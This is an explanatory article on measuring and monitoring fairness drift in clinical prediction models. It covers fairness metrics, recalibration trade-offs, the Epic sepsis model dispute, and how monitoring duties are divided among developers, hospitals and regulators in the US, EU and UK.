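The calibration gap is zero, but the gap in positive rate is 30 percentage points and the gap in sensitivity is 32. Older patients are more likely to get a warning when they need one, and more likely to set off a false alarm.

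The hospital could close the sensitivity gap by adding alerts for 450 of the younger patients with a 10% risk. Their risk is below the level at which the hospital considers an alert worthwhile, so the net benefit for younger patients would drop from 25 to −31. The hospital could instead withhold alerts for 214 older patients with a 30% risk, but that would cut the net benefit for older patients to 36 without helping anyone.

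Equal error rates cause a different conflict when outcome rates differ between groups, because alerts are then right more often in the group with the higher rate. If the earlier sepsis model had its sensitivity of 60% and specificity of 84% in two groups, its alerts would be right 30% of the time where 10% of patients develop sepsis and 49% of the time where 20% do. A nurse would have to interpret the same alert differently depending on the patient's group. Only a perfect model could avoid this. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (Neher and Wolfson, 2026) therefore makes the choice of measure depend on the clinical use.

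Outcome rates often differ widely between groups. *Dynamic Prediction of Emergency Department Admissions Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence* reports on 77,481 visits in which 56% of patients aged 65 or over needed admission, compared with 31% of younger patients. The AUC was 0.81 in both groups, but sensitivity could still differ because a single alert threshold falls at a different point in each group's range of risks.

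### Choosing a measure

Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026), in *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, found 63 fairness measures in 42 publications. Researchers had designed only 19 of them for health care, and only one, subgroup net benefit, captures whether acting on the model does a group more good than harm. The review suggests narrowing the choice with three questions:

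1. Are the recorded outcomes an acceptable standard? If they reflect unequal access to care, it is better to compare how often the model flags each group than to compare error rates.
2. Do clinicians use the risk itself or only the alert? Calibration and AUC suit a risk that a doctor discusses with a patient, while sensitivity and predictive value describe alerts at one threshold.
3. Which aspect of performance affects the decision?

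Matos and colleagues recommend comparing AUCs between groups if the team also compares calibration, preferably with a calibration plot for each group. They also recommend subgroup net benefit when the threshold has a clear clinical reason. They advise against equalised odds, a popular measure that combines the gaps in sensitivity and false-positive rate, because the result is hard to interpret. They also advise against the gap in accuracy (the share of all patients classified correctly), which gives missed cases and false alarms equal weight.

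One way to answer the third question is to consider the harm each kind of error causes. In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) give priority to missed cases for a readmission model that allocates home visits, because a false alarm mainly wastes resources. For sepsis they also compare missed cases, but at a fixed alarm rate, since a model could otherwise catch more cases by sending more alerts. When a predicted risk of death informs a conversation about limiting treatment, more false alarms in one group could add to existing inequalities in end-of-life care. For a heart-risk score with a fixed treatment threshold, calibration near that threshold matters most.

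*The ethics of data mining in healthcare* describes selecting a fairness measure as a policy choice. Clinicians and patients therefore have as much claim to make that choice as analysts do, and they need to choose the measure, like the alarm limits, before the model goes live.

A small gap can also mean that predictions are equally poor for everyone. THIS Institute's *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* warns that fairness corrections often worsen results for the groups a model served well without improving results for the rest. Matos's team prefers to set a minimum acceptable performance for every group. Under that rule, the hospital in the example would leave its alerts unchanged, because both age groups benefit.

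### Ten years of surgery at US veterans' hospitals

Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, studied fairness drift in 1,739,666 operations at hospitals of the US Department of Veterans Affairs between 2013 and 2023. They trained random forests, which average many decision trees, on 2013 data to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. The models did not use race as an input. The team then measured performance by self-reported race and sex every quarter from 2014 to 2023.

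They compared the original models with versions updated whenever an ADWIN monitor detected worse calibration across all patients. Every update recalibrated the model without refitting it. Over the ten years, the mortality model needed two updates, the pneumonia model four and the readmission model six.

| Model and measure | Groups | Without updates | With updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, accuracy | Black and White patients | Gap grew | Both groups improved, but the gap remained |
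| Readmission, accuracy | Women and men | Gap grew | Gap returned to near its original size |
| Death, accuracy | Women and men | Gap grew | Gap grew more slowly |
| Pneumonia, accuracy | Women and men | Gap grew | No clear effect |
| Pneumonia, calibration error | Women and men | Gap narrowed | Updates undid the narrowing |

In 2013 the pneumonia model was 1.3 percentage points more accurate for Black patients than for White patients. Accuracy then fell in both groups, but faster among Black patients. Only about 2% of patients developed pneumonia, so the model's accuracy depends almost entirely on false alarms. The faster decline therefore means that false alarms increased more among Black patients, and the specificity figures confirm this. The readmission model also lost accuracy, but at a similar rate in both groups, so its gap stayed stable. Calibration gaps by race were also mostly stable,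 but increased in 2023 for pneumonia and readmission.

In the 2013 test data, the pneumonia model was 9 points more accurate for women than for men, but its sensitivity was 18 points lower for women. Women developed pneumonia less often, and a model can be accurate for a low-risk group while missing many of its few cases. The accuracy gap favoured women from the start and grew over the following years, but we can learn little from it about the cases the model missed. Matos and colleagues use this study to illustrate the accuracy gap, one of the measures they advise against.

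The calibration result shows why a narrower gap between groups is not always an improvement. Without updates, the pneumonia model's calibration stayed stable for women and worsened for men, which narrowed the gap. Recalibration helped both groups but helped men more, so the gap widened again. A hospital that rejected the update to keep the gap narrow would have left men with worse predictions without benefiting women.

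The study has several limits. Only 9% of the operations were on women, and the 95% interval for the 18-point sensitivity gap ran from 1 to 34 points. The team compared only Black and White patients because other racial groups were too small. It tested many trends without correcting for their number, though it used a stricter 1% significance level, and it judged some patterns by eye. For the fourth row of the table, the team writes in the discussion that updates reduced some of the drift, but the statistical tests showed no effect.

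These limits make the size of each change uncertain. The study is still good evidence that a fairness check before release does not guarantee that a model will stay fair, and that updates guided by overall calibration affect groups unpredictably. It cannot show what full retraining would have done.

### How an update for everyone can hurt a minority

In a simple case, a model predicts a 10% risk for each of 1,000 people. The event happens to 54 of the 900 people in group A (6%) and 12 of the 100 in group B (12%). The overall rate is 6.6%, so the team recalibrates everyone's predicted risk to 6.6%.

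| | People | Actual rate | Error before the update | Error after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 900 | 6% | 4 points too high | 0.6 points too high |
| Group B | 100 | 12% | 2 points too low | 5.4 points too low |
| Average size of error | 1,000 | | 3.8 points | 1.1 points |

The update improves the overall measures: the average error has dropped by almost three-quarters, and the ratio of observed to expected events is now exactly 1. But if doctors treat everyone with a predicted risk of 8% or more, they would have treated all 1,000 people before the update and would treat nobody after it. Group A would avoid unnecessary treatment, but group B would also go untreated, even though its true risk is above the threshold.

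Retraining can have the same effect. In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) took a model that predicted public health insurance coverage from Nebraska census data and applied it in Louisiana. Retraining it for everyone raised the overall AUC from 0.69 to 0.73. But when the researchers searched for people whom the retrained model served badly, they found a subgroup in which its AUC was 0.42, worse than guessing. When they changed the model only for the people most affected by the move, the AUC was 0.66 in that subgroup and 0.75 overall. The subgroup was small enough that the confidence intervals for its two AUCs overlapped, and the example involves a move between states rather than change over time.

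A second case from the same study had a simpler remedy. A readmission model lost 6 points of accuracy when it moved from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which serves many poor and uninsured patients. It lost 15 points in a subgroup that made up 42% of the patients. The method pointed to the number of emergency visits, and the team found that the two hospitals extracted this input differently. Starting with a fairness correction would have hidden this data fault. After the team fixed it, changes in the mix of inputs no longer caused a significant loss in any subgroup.

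### Checking whether a gap has really changed

After updating a model, a hospital will want to know whether the gap between groups has narrowed. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (Ceross and Zhu, 2026) shows that even samples that look large can give the wrong answer. As with the diabetes model, chance makes an absolute gap look bigger than it is, especially when the gap is small.

In one of their examples, the old model has a sensitivity of 50% in both groups, and the updated model has 50% in one group and 55% in the other, so the update has created a gap of 5 points. An audit of 500 patients with the outcome in one group and 2,000 in the other will, on average, find a gap of about 2 points in the old model, where none exists, and so will estimate the increase as only about 3 points. Averaging ten such audits reduces the random variation in the estimate but does not correct this underestimate.

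Ceross and Zhu also simulated 2,000 audits of updated models, each covering ten periods with 1,250 people per period. They tested whether the sensitivity gap had changed by more than half a percentage point. With one standard method for calculating 95% intervals, 78 audits led to a correct conclusion, 3 to a wrong one and 1,919 to none. Another standard method, applied to the same data, led to 376 correct conclusions and 43 wrong ones. Of the wrong conclusions, 13 were that the gap had undergone a reduction that had not happened. A hospital that tries several methods and reports the one with a clear answer could easily reassure itself falsely.

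The monitoring plan should therefore specify the margin and the method, and the report should give each group's figures alongside the gap. In census data on employment, regular updating narrowed the average gap in false-positive rate between Black and White people by 0.7 points, but the rate for Black people rose by 0.6 points. When the researchers weighted the same records to represent the population, the gap widened instead.

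### Comparing the remedies

Separate alarms for each group would have revealed the problem in group B. When women have only one operation in eleven, as in the veterans' hospitals, an overall monitor reacts weakly to a decline among them. But small groups take years to produce enough events, and each added chart brings more false alarms. The alarm limits also have to fit local patients. In simulations by Roy and colleagues, a CUSUM chart tracked the fairness gap, and its errors depended much more on which patients were randomly sampled than on the disease, so limits tuned on one sample did not suit another.

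Recalibration by group would set the predicted risk at 6% for group A and 12% for group B. This corrects the error directly, but with only 12 events, group B's true rate could plausibly be from 7% to 20%. A cautious team can move group B's predicted risk part of the way from the overall rate towards 12%, and move it further as events accumulate.

Recalibration does not necessarily equalise error rates. In 48 test runs on synthetic data, Roy's team measured the gaps between groups in sensitivity and false-positive rate. Recalibrating each group separately narrowed the larger gap in only 19 runs, while separate alert thresholds narrowed it in all 48. This is expected, given the conflict between calibration and equal error rates. But with separate thresholds, two patients with the same risk can get different care, so a hospital needs a stronger reason to use them than to recalibrate.

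A team can also reject any update that worsens a group's performance by more than a fixed margin. Such a limit would have stopped the change to 6.6%, which raised group B's error by 3.4 points. The limit should apply to each group's own performance, since a limit on the gap between groups would also have stopped the pneumonia recalibration that helped men more than women. Fairness should not replace accuracy as the only goal. Motta, Li and colleagues, in *Analysing the Impact of Data Distribution Shifts on Model Fairness*, simulated loan decisions after a population had changed, and found that retraining for either goal alone made the model worse on the other. Until outcomes arrive, the team can at least check whether one group has far more prediction flips than another.

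More data from small groups would make all these remedies more reliable. If chart review is expensive, staff can review the charts of every patient in group B and a sample of group A, then correct the overall figures for the uneven sampling. Hospitals can also pool their results. Giving group B's records extra weight in training increases their influence on the model but adds no information about group B.

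Pausing the model for one group is the most drastic remedy. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) lists when fairness drift justifies a pause among the questions that still need guidance. A hospital can apply the earlier net-benefit test to each group separately and pause the model for any group where the result is negative. If the model still helps a group, but less than it helps others, pausing it would take that help away. As with any pause, the affected group needs a fallback.

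### Using race or sex in the correction

Recalibration by group makes a person's race or sex directly affect the prediction, which is open to technical, legal and ethical objections.

The technical objection is that race is a crude category. It can stand in for poverty, an untreated illness or a hospital's testing habits, and a correction based on race will fail when the underlying cause changes. A team that can measure the cause should use it instead of race. But leaving race out does not make a model neutral. The veterans' models did not use race, yet the pneumonia model's performance still diverged between Black and White patients over time.

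Including a sensitive characteristic in a model sometimes helps the people concerned. Matos and colleagues describe a model that predicts whether patients with glaucoma will need surgery. The gap in positive rate between women and men fell from 0.13 to 0.04 when the inputs included sensitive characteristics such as sex. In a British study of type 2 diabetes, models that included ethnicity gave a higher net benefit for Asian and Black participants than models that left it out.

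Anti-discrimination law may forbid a correction that treats two otherwise identical patients differently because of race or sex. A rule that looks neutral can also be unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group, so ignoring group differences is not automatically safe. A hospital can measure performance by group without using the group in any prediction. The law differs between countries, so the hospital needs legal advice before it introduces a correction by group.

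Such a correction raises ethical concerns because it can suggest that racial differences in health are natural and can turn past neglect into a lower predicted need. Supporters can answer that group B in the example loses treatment if nobody corrects its predicted risk, whatever the cause of the difference. Sex differs from race here because it is more often linked to biological differences that affect disease.

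The case for a correction is strongest when the outcome is reliable, the error would change people's treatment and no better input is available. Even then, the team should set a date to review the correction and keep looking for the cause of the error. The case is weak when the recorded outcomes depend on who received care.

### Missing and unreliable group data

A hospital can compare a model's performance across groups only if it knows which patients belong to each group. Excluding patients with no recorded ethnicity may leave out the people for whom the model works worst. Matos and colleagues cite a study of Epic's deterioration index, which estimates hospital patients' risk of getting worse. The AUC was higher for most groups than for the reference group, but 7% lower for patients of unknown ethnicity. Monitoring reports should therefore show results for patients of unknown ethnicity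 separately.

Errors in recording which group patients belong to usually make gaps between groups look smaller. If two groups are equally large and the hospital has recorded 20% of each as belonging to the other, a true sensitivity gap of 10 percentage points would appear as 6. Guessing ethnicity from names or addresses creates the same problem, so it is better to ask patients, explain why, and let them decline.

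Broad categories can also hide gaps. Roy and colleagues cite research on chest X-ray models in which underdiagnosis was highest among patients who belonged to more than one disadvantaged group, even when the overall AUC exceeded 0.90. Separate reports on age, race and sex could miss a problem that affects older Black women. But each added characteristic divides patients into smaller groups, which soon become too small to assess, so a hospital has to choose a few combinations in advance.

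Some useful groupings need no demographic data. Singh's method searches the model's inputs for groups of patients whose predictions have become much worse. A hospital can also compare patients who have had a certain test with those who haven't. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (2026) studies how adding a source of data to a model changes the ranking of patients with and without that data. For example, if a new version uses chest scans, patients without a scan may fall below patients with one on a priority list, even though nobody's health has changed.

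### Unfair labels and unequal access to care

Error rates compare predictions with recorded outcomes, so they cannot reveal unfairness in the records themselves. The best-known example is a US model that chose patients for extra support. Obermeyer and colleagues found in 2019 that it gave Black patients lower scores than White patients who were equally ill. The model predicted the cost of care well overall, but its developers had used cost as a substitute for need. Black patients had historically had less access to care, which lowered their recorded costs.

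Equal measured error rates can hide unequal performance when one group is underdiagnosed. In a hypothetical example, 100 people in each of two groups need treatment. Doctors diagnose all 100 in the first group but only 60 in the second. The model flags 80 of the diagnosed people in the first group and 48 in the second, so its measured sensitivity is 80% in both. If it flags none of the undiagnosed people, its true sensitivity in the second group is 48%. Retraining on the same records would preserve the problem, and recalibrating by group would make it worse by matching the second group's predicted risks to its artificially low diagnosis rate.

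Measuring devices can have a similar effect. Roy and colleagues cite a 2020 study of pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin. The devices missed dangerously low oxygen three times as often in Black patients as in White patients. A model that uses oximeter readings as an input will tend to underestimate risk for Black patients. If its label also comes from the oximeter, the error will not appear in any performance figure.

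Unequal responses to alerts also distort the comparison. Suppose patients with alerts have the same 30% risk of an event in two groups, but staff respond promptly only in the first group and prevent half of its events. The recorded event rates are then 15% in the first group and 30% in the second, so the model seems to overestimate risk in the first group, which gets better care. Lowering that group's predicted risks could lead staff to withdraw the treatment that was protecting it.

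To find such problems, a hospital needs evidence that does not depend on who received care. Clinicians can examine a random sample from each group, including people the model never flagged, and judge who needed help. Analysts can also check whether the model flags equally ill people at the same rate in each group, which Matos and colleagues call conditional statistical parity. Their example is prostate biopsies, which reliably identify cancer in the men who have them but provide no information about men who were never referred. If referral rates differ between groups in ways that known risk factors cannot explain, that would be a reason to investigate.

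## Dividing the duty to monitor among developers, health providers and regulators

No single organisation has all the information needed for the checks described so far. The developer has the model's parameters and training records, and can compare results from every hospital that uses the model. The hospital knows what happened to its patients, which groups they belong to and when its laboratory changed a test. Clinicians see one patient at a time, but may be the first to notice that a score makes no sense.

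The developer's access to data from many sites matters most when events are rare. A hospital with ten events a month needs 14 months to collect the 140 events needed to detect a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 70%. Twenty such hospitals together collect them in three weeks. But pooled figures can hide a failure at one site. If sensitivity dropped to 40% at one of the twenty hospitals, the combined figure would fall only from 80% to 78%.

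Clinicians cannot judge accuracy from experience alone. Suppose a nurse answers five alerts a week, and the share of alerts that are right falls from 25% to 15%. True alerts would fall from about five a month to about three, and the nurse could easily mistake that for a quiet month. But the nurse might notice immediately if the model had used another patient's temperature.

US provider groups have asked the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices. They argue that the makers are best equipped to evaluate these tools, according to *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026). The argument is good for a model's design but weaker for its performance in use, because a company cannot count the cases its model missed unless hospitals report who became ill.

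The table suggests an owner for each task.

| Task | Natural owner | What the owner needs from others |
|---|---|---|
| List the most important inputs and known weaknesses | Developer | Reports of failures from hospitals |
| Check live inputs for missing or altered values | Hospital IT team | Expected ranges from the developer; notice of new tests from the laboratory |
| Choose the alert threshold | Hospital's clinical lead | Sensitivity and false alarms at each threshold, measured on local patients |
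| Measure local accuracy and fairness gaps | Hospital's data scientist | Stored scores and version numbers from the developer; clinicians' review of doubtful outcomes |
| Compare hospitals | Developer | Event counts from every hospital, using one definition of the outcome |
| Repair or retrain the model | Developer | Outcomes and examples of wrong predictions |
| Override one prediction | Treating clinician | The inputs behind the score |
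| Pause the model on a ward or across the hospital | Named clinical lead, with a deputy on call | A working off switch, agreed limits and a fallback for staff |
| Restart the model | Hospital oversight committee | Evidence that the fault is gone |
| Withdraw the model everywhere | Developer, or a regulator with the power to order it | Reports from all hospitals |
| Set minimum duties and enforce them | Regulator | Monitoring results from developers and hospitals |

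Hospitals have to secure much of what the third column lists by contract. Stanford HAI, an AI research institute, notes that US law lets developers disclaim liability and warranties when they license tools to health care organisations, so they have little incentive to reveal weaknesses. A purchasing contract can require the developer to supply raw scores, announce changes and share what it learns from other sites, and a hospital has more power to negotiate these terms before it signs than after a fault appears.

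Within a hospital, monitoring involves several departments. IHI describes organisations that make a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT professional jointly responsible for each model. Laboratory staff need to be involved too. At Clalit, they would have known about the new LDH kit months before the monitoring system flagged it. ADLM, an association for laboratory medicine, has urged the FDA to include laboratory professionals in overseeing algorithms that order or interpret tests.

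Even when responsibility for a tool is shared, someone must have the authority to decide what to do if it fails at night. Marcus Schabacker, who heads the patient-safety nonprofit ECRI, told a conference in November 2026 that hospitals should settle who decides before they introduce a tool. Health Data Management's report of the talk, *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), distinguishes between overriding a device immediately, suspending it across a unit and bringing it back. Different people can make these decisions. A nurse can reasonably ignore one alert, but restarting a model after a fault requires evidence that a nurse does not have.

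Schabacker also questioned how much protection a human reviewer provides. A hospital can require a clinician to look at every X-ray that software has read, but a brief glance may miss important errors, and the hospital will not know unless it audits the reviewers. An expert quoted by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, adds that it is unrealistic to ask overstretched clinicians to audit every output. Clinical review can therefore supplement the hospital's own measurements but not replace them.

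### The dispute over Epic's sepsis model

Epic's sepsis model is a well-documented case of divided responsibility. Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The company reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, based on three sites.

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital admissions and found an AUC of 0.63. At the alert threshold they studied, the model had a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83%. Of every 1,000 admissions, it flagged about 22 of the 66 with sepsis and about 159 without it. Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that 56% of US hospitals and health systems are Epic customers, so a gap this large between claimed and measured accuracy could affect many patients.

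The difference between the two figures has several possible causes. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) mentions that the first version used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so the model's measured performance could partly reflect the doctor's suspicion. The paper also mentions that some tests compared the model's predictions with nonclinical outcome labels, and that the model may not have suited hospitals unlike those in its training data.

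A later study supports the last explanation. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes an analysis of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals between 2020 and 2022. The model's AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across the hospitals. The model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, perhaps because sepsis is harder to tell apart from other problems in sicker patients. Each hospital could have measured its own AUC, but only someone with results from all nine could have seen this pattern.

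Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that each hospital chooses the score at which alerts appear. That is true, but a hospital can choose well only if it has tested the model on its own patients.

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) compared Epic's figures with independent tests of its prediction tools published between 2018 and August 2025.

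| Epic model | AUC reported by Epic | Average AUC in independent tests | Test populations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration | 0.80 | 0.79 | 15 |
| Sepsis, first version | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 11 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 7 |
| Death within a year | 0.89 | 0.76 | 3 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 2 |

The deterioration model performed about as well as Epic had reported, so the company's figures were not always too high. For the sepsis model, all 11 results fell below Epic's range. Results varied so much between sites that the averages are a poor guide to any one hospital. The last two rows are also based on very few studies. Patel and colleagues warn that unfavourable results may have gone unpublished, which would make the averages too high. Publication bias could also make them too low, since a failure in such a widely used product is attractive to publish.

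In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, Epic responded that the studies mostly examined first-generation models. It said that hospitals can now adapt its current sepsis model to their own patients, and that independent researchers had validated this version at four health systems. Epic also said it already advises customers to test and customise models locally.

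The four-system study by Wong's team supports much of this reply. It covered 227,091 encounters in Michigan, Oregon, Georgia and Ohio, where the new model made live predictions while the old version ran silently alongside it. The new version did better at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. It also did better when the team counted only predictions made before clinicians had ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture.

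All four health systems had adapted the new version of the sepsis model to their own historical data before using it, so the study did not test it without that step. To reach a sensitivity of 60%, one site needed an alert threshold of 14 and another needed 37, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few. At that sensitivity, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

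The sensitivity figure also leaves out some patients. On Epic's advice, the team ignored scores from the first hour of care if the patient had no blood count yet, and excluded people who met the criteria for sepsis in that time. These excluded patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed cases lowers sensitivity there from 60% to 42%. Staff may well have recognised many of them without a model, since they were already ill on arrival, but a hospital needs to know that the model cannot help with these patients.

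The study's definition of sepsis also depended on doctors' decisions, because it required orders for a culture and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt both. That could make the model look more accurate than it is, whereas a treatment that prevents the event would make it look less accurate. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in recorded sepsis rates after the switch, which makes a large effect less likely.

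Local adaptation also makes the hospital responsible for part of the developer's work. Once each hospital has its own version, Epic's average AUC no longer describes any of them. Epic recommends using at least 35,000 hospital or emergency encounters to adapt the model. A hospital with 2,000 a month would need almost a year and a half of records, and its tests and coding may have changed during that time.

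An improved version also helps only the hospitals that install it. By August 2025, almost three years after the new version came out, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 organisations still used the original.

### Monitoring duties in the United States

A company whose model counts as a medical device must investigate complaints and tell the FDA about serious harm. The FDA can order a company to study certain devices after release, for example when a failure would probably have serious health consequences. But no general rule requires companies to recalculate a model's accuracy at the hospitals that use it, or requires hospitals to send companies data on patient outcomes.

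FDA authorisation therefore does not replace local checks. Lunde (2026) searched for studies of 1,357 authorised AI devices and found only three that researchers had evaluated on outcomes such as deaths, illness or readmissions. The search could have missed unpublished work, but even several times that number would be a tiny share of the authorised devices.

In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in the real world. It asked which measures people use, where they get the data and what prompts them to investigate. The request was neither a rule nor guidance, and it created no duties.

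FDA duties apply only if the model is a medical device. A 2016 law excludes some software that supports clinicians' decisions, provided that the clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations. In January 2026 the FDA issued new guidance on which software is excluded. Goodman and Morgan (2026), in *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, say that the guidance relaxed key requirements and that research now has to keep up with deployment. The developer of an excluded tool has no duty to monitor it under device rules, and monitoring falls to the hospital by default.

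Others think the FDA is still too rigid. Dreyer and Hillis (2026), in *The FDA's AI Double-Talk*, criticise it for defending its existing system when a petition argued that the system does not fit newer kinds of AI. Fewer checks before release would make monitoring afterwards more important, so anyone arguing for fewer checks needs to explain who will do the monitoring.

Anti-discrimination law places a duty directly on organisations that deploy a tool, such as hospitals, even if a vendor built it. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination based on race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule applied the ban to tools that support clinical decisions. From May 2025, it required organisations to make reasonable efforts to find tools whose inputs measure any of these characteristics, and to reduce the risk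 of discrimination from each one.

Most clinical models use age or sex, so the rule applies to most of them. However, it does not prescribe a statistical test, and choosing which models to check by their inputs can miss a problem. The surgery models in the veterans' study did not use race, yet false alarms from the pneumonia model rose faster among Black patients. A hospital that checked for racial bias only in tools that use race would not have examined that model. The general ban on discrimination would still apply to it, so it is safer to compare outcomes by group for every important model.

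### Monitoring duties in Europe

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to collect and analyse data on a device's performance throughout its life. They must follow a written plan that includes indicators and threshold values for reassessing benefits and risks. This comes much closer than US law to requiring the kind of plan described earlier, although manufacturers still depend on hospitals for data on patients' outcomes.

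The AI Act will give deployers a share of the work. Providers of high-risk systems, the Act's term for those who develop and supply them, will have to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life. A hospital will have to:

- monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and tell the provider about relevant problems;
- assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority;
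- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, where it controls them;
- suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think that the system presents a risk.

The duty to suspend partly settles who may switch a model off. But the hospital monitors according to the provider's instructions, so vague instructions will lead to weak monitoring. Six months of logs would also be too short for a model that predicts one-year outcomes, so hospitals will need to keep its predictions longer.

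An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and to 2 December 2027 for a separate list of uses that includes emergency patient triage and health insurance pricing. In the meantime, the device rules still apply to manufacturers.

In Great Britain, regulations in force since June 2025 require manufacturers to run a post-market surveillance system, which collects and reviews evidence about a device after it goes on sale. Harvey (2026) writes in *Sharp focus* that the UK, the EU and the US all moved more of their oversight of medical AI from approval to real-world use during 2026. Harvey expects conditional authorisation and monitoring duties to benefit patients only if authorities enforce and fund the monitoring properly. Otherwise, a model could reach patients sooner without anyone collecting the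 promised evidence.

### Models that nobody clearly has to monitor

Wellness apps are one gap, because the FDA generally does not regulate low-risk products that promote a healthy lifestyle and make no claim to diagnose or treat disease. Its January 2026 guidance extended this category to some wearables that estimate values such as blood pressure. An app that warns people with diabetes of dangerous glucose levels is still a medical device, but an app that infers low mood from typing speed may not be one if its developer calls the result a wellness score.

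The Bipartisan Policy Center (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that some developers intentionally design tools to fall outside the FDA's jurisdiction, for example by avoiding medical claims. Often no hospital is involved, so the developer also deploys the tool and is the only party with the data. Consumer law forbids false advertising about accuracy but does not generally require a company to measure it.

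Administrative tools are another gap in regulation. The 2016 law excludes software for running a health facility from the definition of a device, and the Section 1557 rule on decision tools concerns clinical decisions, so a model that predicts missed appointments usually gets little scrutiny. In one of the independent tests of Epic's model for predicting missed appointments, the AUC was 0.58. If a clinic double-books patients who are predicted to miss their appointments, those who do turn up may wait longer or get less time with a doctor. The clinic could reasonably monitor such a model less often than a sepsis model, but it should still check which patients its errors harm.

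The regulatory status of models that hospitals build for themselves is less clear in the United States. In its response to the White House's AI action plan, UC San Diego says that the FDA's nonbinding guidance has left health systems confused about which tools count as medical devices. The university adds that researchers and AI companies can face more scrutiny than suppliers of records software for models that do the same thing.

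EU law is more definite. A hospital may make a device for its own use without meeting all the requirements for companies, if no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs. In return, it must review its experience of using the device and correct any problems.

### Special rules for academic medical centres

Scott Gottlieb, who led the FDA from 2017 to 2019, proposed in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2026 that Congress create a separate framework for models that American academic medical centres both develop and use. These models would still be regulated, but not under the rules for commercial devices. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* summarises the proposal, and three experts RAPS interviewed supported it.

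An academic centre that builds its own model has the model's parameters, the outcome data and the clinicians in one organisation, so it can find and repair a fault without negotiating with a vendor. Rules designed for a company that sells one product to hundreds of hospitals don't suit such a centre well, and the cost of a full regulatory application could discourage a hospital from updating a model that needs it.

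Laboratory medicine offers a precedent. Penn LDI's *How AI's Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety* mentions a 2024 commentary by Herman, Reece and Weissman on lessons for local AI oversight from the regulation of clinical laboratories. US laboratories must have a qualified director, check how their tests perform and, for many tests, analyse samples sent by an outside programme. Hospitals could likewise run their models on outside test cases, although this would check the software and not whether the model still suited their own patients.

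One objection to a special system for academic centres is that a patient's risk depends on what a model does, regardless of who built it. UC San Diego's complaint about unequal scrutiny supports common rules for tools with the same function, and a special system could add another inequality. It would not help a community hospital that builds a model, and it would need rules for when a centre shares its model with a partner hospital, where the patients and laboratory differ.

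A second objection is that the centre would judge its own work. Researchers who have spent years on a model may be slow to conclude that it has failed. A lighter system is still possible, but someone outside the development team should see the monitoring results and be able to demand a pause.

Healthcare Dive reported in 2025 that Gottlieb, a partner at a venture capital firm and a board member of the medical AI company Tempus AI, wanted the FDA to exempt more decision-support software from review before release. These business interests are a reason to ask what monitoring Congress would require in exchange for lighter rules, though they do not make Gottlieb's argument wrong.

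Other proposals would centralise oversight. In an article from Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, Bergman suggests that Congress create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight, funded by developers' fees, to certify autonomous AI against a performance standard. A central office could compare hospitals, which Gottlieb's centres could not do alone. But a one-time certification, like any test before release, cannot detect later changes in performance, so the office would also need results from continued use.

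### Professional guidance and what hospitals check

Where the law sets no rule, professional guidance is the main standard. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, published joint guidance on the responsible use of AI. It covers governance, privacy, data security, quality monitoring, voluntary reporting of safety problems, assessment of risk and bias, and staff training. The guidance is voluntary, so a hospital doesn't lose its accreditation for ignoring it. The two organisations also announced plans for more detailed playbooks and a voluntary certification.

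IHI suggests a minimum standard for monitoring that a hospital with few analysts could meet. It would set how often someone checks each tool, which measures they report and in what form, and which results trigger a formal review of whether to keep using the tool.

Wong and colleagues say that health systems commonly introduce predictive models without internal validation, citing a national survey by Nong and colleagues published in 2025. In that survey, which used data from 2023, 65% of US hospitals had predictive models. Of these hospitals, 79% used models from the supplier of their records software, 61% had checked accuracy on their own patients, and 44% had checked for bias.

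About two in five hospitals that used predictive models had not checked the models' accuracy locally, and more than half had not checked for bias. Hospitals with higher profit margins and those that built their own models were more likely to have made these checks. If the same pattern holds for monitoring, poorly funded hospitals are the least likely to notice when a model's performance declines, although their patients may differ most from those in the training data.

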